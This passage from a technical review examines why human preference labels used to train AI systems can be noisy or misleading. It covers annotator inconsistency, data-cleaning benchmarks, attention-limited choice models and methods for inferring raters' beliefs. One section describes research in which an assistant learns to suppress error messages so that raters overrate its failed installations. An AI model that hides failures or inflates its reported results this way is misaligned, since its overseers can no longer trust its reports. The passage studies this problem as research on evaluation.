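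They also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent in 56% of cases. This is far above the overall 20%, so annotators with many similar prompts must have been more consistent than those with few, unless the median excludes annotators with no inconsistencies. The 20% is the better summary of the data, though neither number measures how often a typical rater would reverse a choice.

In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent cases involved an identical prompt and response. Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that in 25 of them the annotator probably had no real preference. For example, one person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 at different times. In another 14, the annotator seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. One scored a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model as 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first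 time and evasive the second. In only four cases did the annotator seem confused about the task.

The PluriHarms annotators scored how harmful prompts were. On three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, an annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. Four other pairs each had one prompt that was clearly worse. The cases closest to reversed choices are the 8% in which the annotator scored that prompt as less harmful by more than 15 points.

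Such results can't be converted directly into flip rates. A person who scores two answers as 80 and 70 today and 60 and 50 tomorrow would look inconsistent but would choose the same answer both times. People may also find it easier to compare two answers than to score one. But the results do show that repeated answers can differ for reasons other than recording errors. Someone with no opinion about two greetings may choose differently each time, even if every choice is recorded correctly.

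Removing inconsistent annotators can also change the values inferred from the data. In PluriHarms, it reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistency biases verdicts toward leniency. The scale could also explain this gap, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room for differences of 15 points. Removing inconsistent annotators may therefore partly remove people with more moderate views.

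### Removing or reversing suspect labels

Developers who suspect that some labels are wrong can remove or reverse them. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. Yeh and Li trained the language model Llama3-8B on each cleaned dataset with DPO and scored its answers with a separate reward model. Five of the methods for finding suspect data came in two versions, one that removed the data and one that reversed the labels. The table shows average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

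| Suspect labels | Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o disagrees | Remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| | Reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Smallest reward gaps | Remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| | Reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Six reward models all disagree | Remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
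| | Reverse | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Most of the six disagree | Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| | Reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Smallest gaps in instruction difficulty | Remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| | Reverse | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Removing suspect data worked better than reversing it in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Removal worked better than leaving the data uncleaned in 13 cases, while reversal did so in only three, once by a tiny margin. Of these treatments, only removing the labels that most of the six reward models rejected improved the score on all four datasets.

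False alarms explain part of the difference. In the materials test with 10% of labels reversed, about 34% of the most suspect labels were wrong. If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a method picks out 100 suspects with that accuracy, reversing the suspects corrects 34 labels but makes 66 correct ones wrong, so the number of wrong labels rises to 132. Removing the suspects instead leaves 66 wrong labels out of 900, or 7.3%. Reversing reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the suspect labels are wrong.

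Other comparisons are a problem whichever response the label favors, so removing them can help but reversing the label can't. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspect examples from HelpSteer2, they found many greetings, vague questions and requests that lacked necessary information.

HH-RLHF is a partial exception. Reversing the labels that disagreed with all or most of the six reward models raised the score well above the score without cleaning. *RLTHF* also reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that disagreed with its model, and the trained model's win rate against the starting model rose from 51.0% to 55.7%. On TL;DR, reversing 20% of labels raised the win rate only from 59.4% to 60.2%. The gains on HH-RLHF suggest that many of its labels are backwards, although reward models may simply favor the same responses as the models that judge the results.

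The best amount of data to remove is not a reliable estimate of the error rate. Yeh and Li found that removing 20% to 30% generally worked best, and they note that this matches earlier estimates of the noise in HH-RLHF. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, where Pan and colleagues flagged only 1.4% of comparisons, removing the 40% with the smallest reward gaps led to more wins and ties against the model trained on uncleaned data than removing less did. The average reward was highest when 20% was removed.

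Better results after cleaning also do not prove that the removed labels were wrong. One method in the benchmark ignored the labels and kept the 6,000 prompts with the largest number of descriptive tags, a measure of complexity. On HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, it had the highest rate of wins and ties of all 13 methods. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they can't count the correct labels each method removed, because the true labels are unknown.

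## Raters who misperceive the options

A correctly recorded label can still mislead if the rater misunderstood the answers, for example by skimming them and missing a made-up source in answer B.

Suppose raters would choose by a logit with coefficients of 1 on clarity and 2 on accuracy if they read carefully, but they skim, so a difference in accuracy seems only a quarter as large as it is. Their choices then follow a logit with coefficients of 1 and 0.5, and an analyst will conclude that they care twice as much about clarity as about accuracy, when the opposite is true. A constant flip rate would have left the ratio of the coefficients roughly the same and flattened the tails of the choice curve. Because the choices here follow a logit exactly, the job-change estimator would find no errors.

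Misperception can thus depend on the same features that determine preference. Recording errors can too, as the food stamp surveys showed, but comparing the survey answers with payment records exposed those errors. When raters misperceive the options, the record always matches the choice they made, so checking it against that choice can't expose the error. Validation would require data on what raters would have chosen if they had understood the options, and those data are missing.

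### Reward, attention and defaults

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × [R(A) − R(B)]

R is the reward that the rater would give an answer after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β, which is never negative, scales the effect of the reward difference on the choice. The default η is a tendency to choose A regardless of its merits, perhaps because it comes first or looks more polished. Both β and η can differ from pair to pair. The model is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model when β is 1 and η is 0.

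The idea comes from the theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort of studying the options. If each unit of information takes effort κ to obtain, the theory gives β = 1/κ, so people attend less to differences that are harder to check. Xing uses the equation as an approximation because it follows exactly from the theory only under special conditions.

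A near-even vote can therefore have two causes. If the answers are about equally good, with a reward difference of 0.4, and raters pay full attention, the log-odds are 0.4 and 60% of raters choose A. The log-odds are also 0.4 if A is much better, with a difference of 4, but few raters notice why, so that the attention multiplier is 0.1. The second case could easily occur when B is fluent but contains a subtle but dangerous mistake.

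Labels alone cannot separate reward, attention and defaults. To prove this for one pair, suppose that 60% of raters choose A, so that the log-odds are 0.41. Pick any reward difference D, positive or negative, and any attention multiplier β. Then set the default to

η = 0.41 − βD

The predicted log-odds are η + βD = 0.41, which is exactly what the data show. Every reward difference therefore fits the labels equally well:

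| Assumed reward difference (A minus B) | Attention | Default toward A | Predicted share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1.59 | 60% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.41 | 60% |
| −3 | 1 | 3.41 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 60% |

In the third row, careful readers would strongly prefer B, but A wins most of the votes because of something about its appearance. Comparing more pairs does not help, because each new pair has its own default. Showing each pair in both orders would cancel the part of the default due to position, but not the part due to length or formatting.

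If all defaults are zero, we can infer more from the labels. The multiplier β must then equal 0.41/D, and since β cannot be negative, D must be positive and A is the better answer. However, D could be 0.41 with full attention or 4.1 with a tenth of full attention. The labels therefore show the order within each pair but not the strength of the preference. If the labels split exactly evenly, they don't show the order either, because β might be zero. The assumption that all defaults are zero is partly testable, because it rules out majorities that prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

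Low attention also increases the number of labels needed to learn the order. Suppose an analyst knows that the default is zero and that one answer is better by exactly 1, and wants at most a 5% chance of picking the wrong one. By Xing's formula, this takes at least 4 labels with full attention and at least 325 when β is 0.1. The number grows with 1/β², so halving attention roughly quadruples it.

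### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Uneven attention can mislead a reward model even when defaults are zero and most raters choose the better answer in every pair. In Xing's example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. B and C might be short answers that are easy to tell apart, while A might be long and technical, and so hard to compare with either. The last column shows the Bradley-Terry model that fits best when raters compare each pair equally often.

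| Pair | True reward difference | Attention | Recorded share for the better answer | Share in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The fitted rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the model wrongly ranks B first. It estimates the difference between A and B partly from how each does against C, and B beats C by far more votes than A does. More labels would make the wrong ranking more certain. Sorting the answers by majority vote, ignoring the margins, would give the right order.

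The data do show a sign of the problem, because the log-odds do not add up, as with flipped labels. The log-odds of A over C are 0.4, not 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4. Xing looked for such mismatches in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Among 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, 4.2% of the variation in log-odds did not fit any set of scores. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average, and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty.

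The mismatch is probably real but small, and it became statistically insignificant when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. It is also weak evidence of inattention. Xing points out that pooling votes on different prompts and from different people could cause it, and a constant flip rate could too.

### Response times

Xing recommends treating a near-even split as a possible failure of evaluation, especially when safety is at stake. Developers could then help raters examine the differences that matter, since repeating a comparison adds little if raters don't have time to study it. They could also record how long each decision takes, data that annotation platforms usually have already.

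Xing analysed an older experiment to see whether response times would help. In it, 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. The response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer.

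That is a small amount per decision, though it could add up over many raters. The larger problem is that people could see everything about the bars. They decided faster when they saw a big difference, but a rater who skims two long answers may also decide quickly because they missed the difference. The experiment does not show that response times can distinguish a hidden difference from a small one, and Xing did not test response times on comparisons of AI outputs.

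The bar experiment supports other parts of the model. The effect of a given difference on people's choices varied sixfold from person to person, as it would if β varied. Looking at one bar for an extra second was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as being one step closer to the target. This resembles a default, but people may also look longer at a bar they already intend to choose.

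### Why simple explanations do not help

Choices can depart from preferences for reasons other than inattention. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what we can infer from people's behaviour if they may be irrational in any way at all. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases, habits and mistakes.

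For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. Like the default in Xing's model, this planner accounts for whatever the reward does not explain. Watching the person in different environments helps in inverse reinforcement learning, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it is not enough to determine the reward when the planner is also unknown.

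Several explanations of a rater's choices can be about equally simple, so preferring the simplest theory that fits, as scientists often do, does little to identify what the rater wants. A rater who always picks the longer answer may like long answers and choose what they like, or may like short answers and always choose the opposite of what they want. They may also have no preference and pick the longer answer out of habit, like the people in Lewbel's analysis who always give the same response.

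Armstrong and Mindermann make this precise by measuring complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Take the true reward and planner, however complicated they are. A program that describes them can also compute the person's behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines can turn that behaviour into any of the following explanations:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner just produces the behaviour.
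- The person wants to do exactly what they did, and plans perfectly.
- The person wants the opposite of what they did, and always fails.

Each is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation of any kind. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the true explanation also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from what they want to avoid.

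They also argue that the true explanation is much more complicated than these three, in which case a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong ones. A realistic planner would have to include details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is plausible, but they do not prove it. The whole argument also depends on using a programming language in which the extra steps are short.

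Inference may still be possible despite this result. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. One such assumption is that people choose what they prefer more often than what they don't. This rules out the reversed explanation, much as requiring α0 + α1 to be below 1 rules out the mirror-image solution for recording errors. Distinguishing a rater who likes long answers from one who picks them out of habit would take a further assumption about when habits operate.

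Economists face the same difficulty. In *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, Manski and Sheshinski (2023) consider people who misjudge the utility of each option and choose the one that seems best. If there is no limit on how they misjudge it, any pattern of choices is possible. Manski and Sheshinski conclude that governments rarely know enough about people's preferences and mistakes to work out which choices to restrict.

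### Raters who see only part of what happened

A careful rater can still be misled if the AI system does some of its work out of sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that can install CUDA, software for running programs on Nvidia's graphics chips. The assistant can attempt the installation normally, attempt it with a command that suppresses error messages, or not attempt it. The rater sees only a log. If CUDA does not appear in the log, the rater cannot tell whether the installation failed with its errors hidden or was never attempted.

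In an invented example of how this goes wrong, a rater thinks there is a 20% chance that a silent log hides a failure, and so values the log at 0.2 × (−9) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.8.

| What happened | What the log shows | True value to the rater | Value judged from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | Success | 6 | 6 |
| Failed, errors shown | Error message | −5 | −5 |
| Failed, errors hidden | Nothing | −9 | −1.8 |
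| No attempt | Nothing | 0 | −1.8 |

The rater prefers the hidden failure to the visible one, although the hidden failure is worse. If half of all attempts succeed, a normal attempt is worth 0.5 on average, and an attempt with errors hidden is worth −1.5. Judging from the logs, the rater values hiding the errors at 2.1, so training on the rater's labels teaches the assistant to hide them. Training would stop teaching this only if the rater believed that more than 56% of silent logs hid a failure.

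Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The assistant scores better by making raters overestimate its work more. A rater can also be too suspicious. In a second example, the assistant installs NumPy, a library for numerical computing, and a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the rater assumes that silence means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to produce long logs that the rater doesn't want to read. They call this overjustification. They prove that when the rater's view depends only on what happened, an assistant that learns the wrong behaviour from such labels must show at least one of the two problems.

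Suppose now that the developer knows what the rater believes. The developer will no longer mistake the −1.8 for the value of a hidden failure, because it is an average:

0.2 × value of hidden failure + 0.8 × value of no attempt = −1.8

But −9 and 0 satisfy this equation, and so do −1.8 and −1.8. Lang and colleagues prove that if the rater's beliefs are known, unlimited labels determine the values of all outcomes, except for a constant added to every value and any changes that cancel out in the rater's averages. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the labels determine only the average value of the two. A reward model that wrongly assigned a high value to success with suppressed errors would fit the labels perfectly, and the assistant would still learn to hide failures. In the NumPy example, no changes cancel out,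 so the labels and the rater's beliefs determine all the values up to the constant.

Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater in four versions of the two examples. Standard training never produced the best behaviour. Training that took the rater's beliefs into account produced it in three of the four, although they attributed one of these successes to luck because the labels had left the values ambiguous.

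Real raters' beliefs are much harder to know. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about these beliefs cause at most small errors in the inferred values, but only when the labels leave no ambiguity. They also doubt that people form beliefs about every detail of a complicated task, and suggest modelling raters' expectations about the few features that matter to them.

### Learning what people believe

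Some false beliefs are easy to recognise. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a cafe that has already closed. A program that assumes she knew the opening hours may infer that she likes walking. Allowing for mistaken beliefs adds another possible explanation, that she wanted a drink, which becomes much more likely if she goes on to another cafe.

They also simulated inference about a person with nine days to finish a tedious task, who does it on the last day. One model assumed that she planned well apart from random mistakes. After six days of waiting, it gave a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A second model allowed for the correct explanation, that she gave too much weight to immediate effort, but her waiting alone was never enough to establish this with confidence.

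In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine estimate beliefs and preferences from different data. They first watch a person do tasks with known goals, and find which beliefs about the effects of each action make the person's behaviour most probable. They then hold those beliefs fixed and infer the person's goals in other tasks. The first step needs several tasks, because with only one, a belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain anything the person did.

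They tested the second step in a simulated grid where the person had false beliefs about how to move. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes the person's beliefs are correct, inferred the wrong rewards, while the new method inferred accurate ones. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together from the same behaviour did better than chance but much worse than the new method. One would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's result, since the tasks with known goals supply information that behaviour alone does not.

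In a study with 12 people, Reddy and colleagues used a video game in which players land a spacecraft between two flags. Their program inferred from the players' mistakes that they acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. It then worked out where players expected each action to take the craft and fired the engines that would take it there. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

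This is good evidence that the method can help people, but weaker evidence that it correctly inferred their beliefs. The craft moved 30% more slowly with assistance, which might make the game easier for anyone. The study also did not test whether the program could infer unknown preferences, because the players' goal was always to land between the flags.

A similar approach might work for raters of AI answers. Suppose a developer plants a factual error in answer B. Of the unaided raters, 60% choose answer A, compared with 98% of a second group who are told about the error. The log-odds rise from 0.41 to 3.89. If defaults are zero and the second group gives the error full attention, the first group's attention multiplier for this kind of error is about 0.1. The developer could then correct other comparisons in which accuracy matters, but only if real errors are about as easy to miss as planted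 ones.

### Preferences revealed by uncertain decisions

Laidlaw and Russell show in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that people's uncertainty can make their preferences easier to infer. Whether people would quarantine a traveller who has some symptoms of a dangerous disease but no test result depends on how they value public health against personal freedom. If a perfect test had cleared the traveller, nobody would order a quarantine, so the decision would reveal nothing about those values.

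The main example is a doctor who decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability that the patient is having one, c the loss from treating a healthy patient, and 1 − c the loss from missing a heart attack. Treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)c, and not treating has an expected loss of q(1 − c), so the doctor should treat when q is at least c. We can therefore infer how the doctor weighs the two mistakes from the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. If treatment starts at 20%, c is 0.2, and the doctor considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

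An analyst needs decisions about patients near this threshold. To estimate c to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

log(2/δ) / (pε)

decisions, where p measures how common patients with probabilities near c are. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738. If every case is obvious, p is zero and no number of decisions reveals c.

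The method also works for some doctors who overlook information. Suppose a doctor considers only blood pressure and heart rate but uses them well. An analyst who knows this can calculate the probability of a heart attack from those two facts alone and look for the threshold as before. Laidlaw and Russell show that an analyst who does not know which facts the doctor uses can still infer c from the data under further technical conditions, though this takes many more decisions.

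This is an impressive answer to the claim that irrational choices reveal nothing, but it allows only some kinds of irrationality. The doctor may ignore a test result, but must judge the risk correctly from the remaining facts. Suppose a doctor starts to treat at a true risk of 20%, but believes every risk is twice as high as it is. The doctor's perceived threshold is then 40%, so c is 0.4 and the doctor considers a missed heart attack only 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. A well-informed doctor with c at 0.2 would make the same decisions, and we could distinguish the two only with further evidence about their beliefs.

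### Changing attention while the options stay the same

Experimenters can study attention by making the same options easier or harder to examine. If people's choices change but their preferences don't, the difference must come from how they examined the options. Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) used this approach in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, which reports an online experiment with 2,135 people and 12,297 choices. The options were gambles, and people had to solve a small mental task to understand them. The experimenters varied which options were available and set the task at one of three difficulty levels. They always included a default option that was worse than the others but took no effort to understand.

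The default helps to measure attention. Suppose a menu contains only A and the default. Everyone who examines A chooses it, so if 20% choose the default, 20% did not examine A. Suppose the same is true of B, people examine each option independently, and 70% of people prefer A to B. On a menu with A, B and the default, the share choosing A is

0.8 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 61%

B gets 35% and the default gets 4%. Among people who chose A or B, A's share is 63% instead of 70%. If only half of people examined each option, A's share would be 57%. An analyst who has learned the attention rate from the smaller menus can solve for the true 70%.

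This simple model of independent attention fitted the experiment only when the options were hardest to understand. A more flexible model, in which attention to one option can depend on the others, fitted at all three levels of difficulty. Aguiar and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that preferences were the same at every level while attention changed. They estimated that up to 24% of people chose something other than their best option at the hardest level, 17% at the medium level and 4% at the easiest.

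The usual random utility model, which assumes that people consider every option, also fitted the choices well at the hardest level and at the easiest. But it implied different preferences at the two levels, even though the options were the same. An analyst with data from only one level would have had no reason to doubt the model, which is a strong argument for deliberately varying attention.

The experimenters knew that the default was worse than every other option, and they observed choices from every possible menu. Comparisons of AI answers usually lack these advantages. The experiment also studied whether people examined an option at all, whereas a rater may read both answers and still miss the one sentence that matters. Developers could still apply the same idea by giving some raters more time, better tools or a list of claims to check, and seeing whether the votes change.

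Misperceptions would do less harm if they averaged out. Aguiar and Kashaev (2017), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, examined this possibility using an experiment in which people divided a budget between goods by choosing a point on a graph. For most participants, a standard test that assumes they read the prices correctly rejects the theory that they maximise a stable utility function. When Aguiar and Kashaev allowed for the possibility that people misread prices by amounts that average zero, they could no longer reject the theory.

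To check that assumption, they used data from another experiment, in which 25 people tried to locate given points on a similar graph. In each of 27 trials, the average ratio of the perceived to the true position did not differ significantly from 1. With so few people, moderate biases could have gone unnoticed. Their version of the assumption also requires the errors to be unrelated to the true prices, and the data could not show whether they were.

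Even errors that average to zero affect the inferred strength of preferences. In a probit, if misperception adds as much variance as the unobserved part of utility, all the coefficients shrink by 29%. Their ratios stay the same, so the analyst can still tell which features matter most. This holds only if the misperception is unrelated to those features, which is not the case when raters find accuracy harder to judge than clarity.
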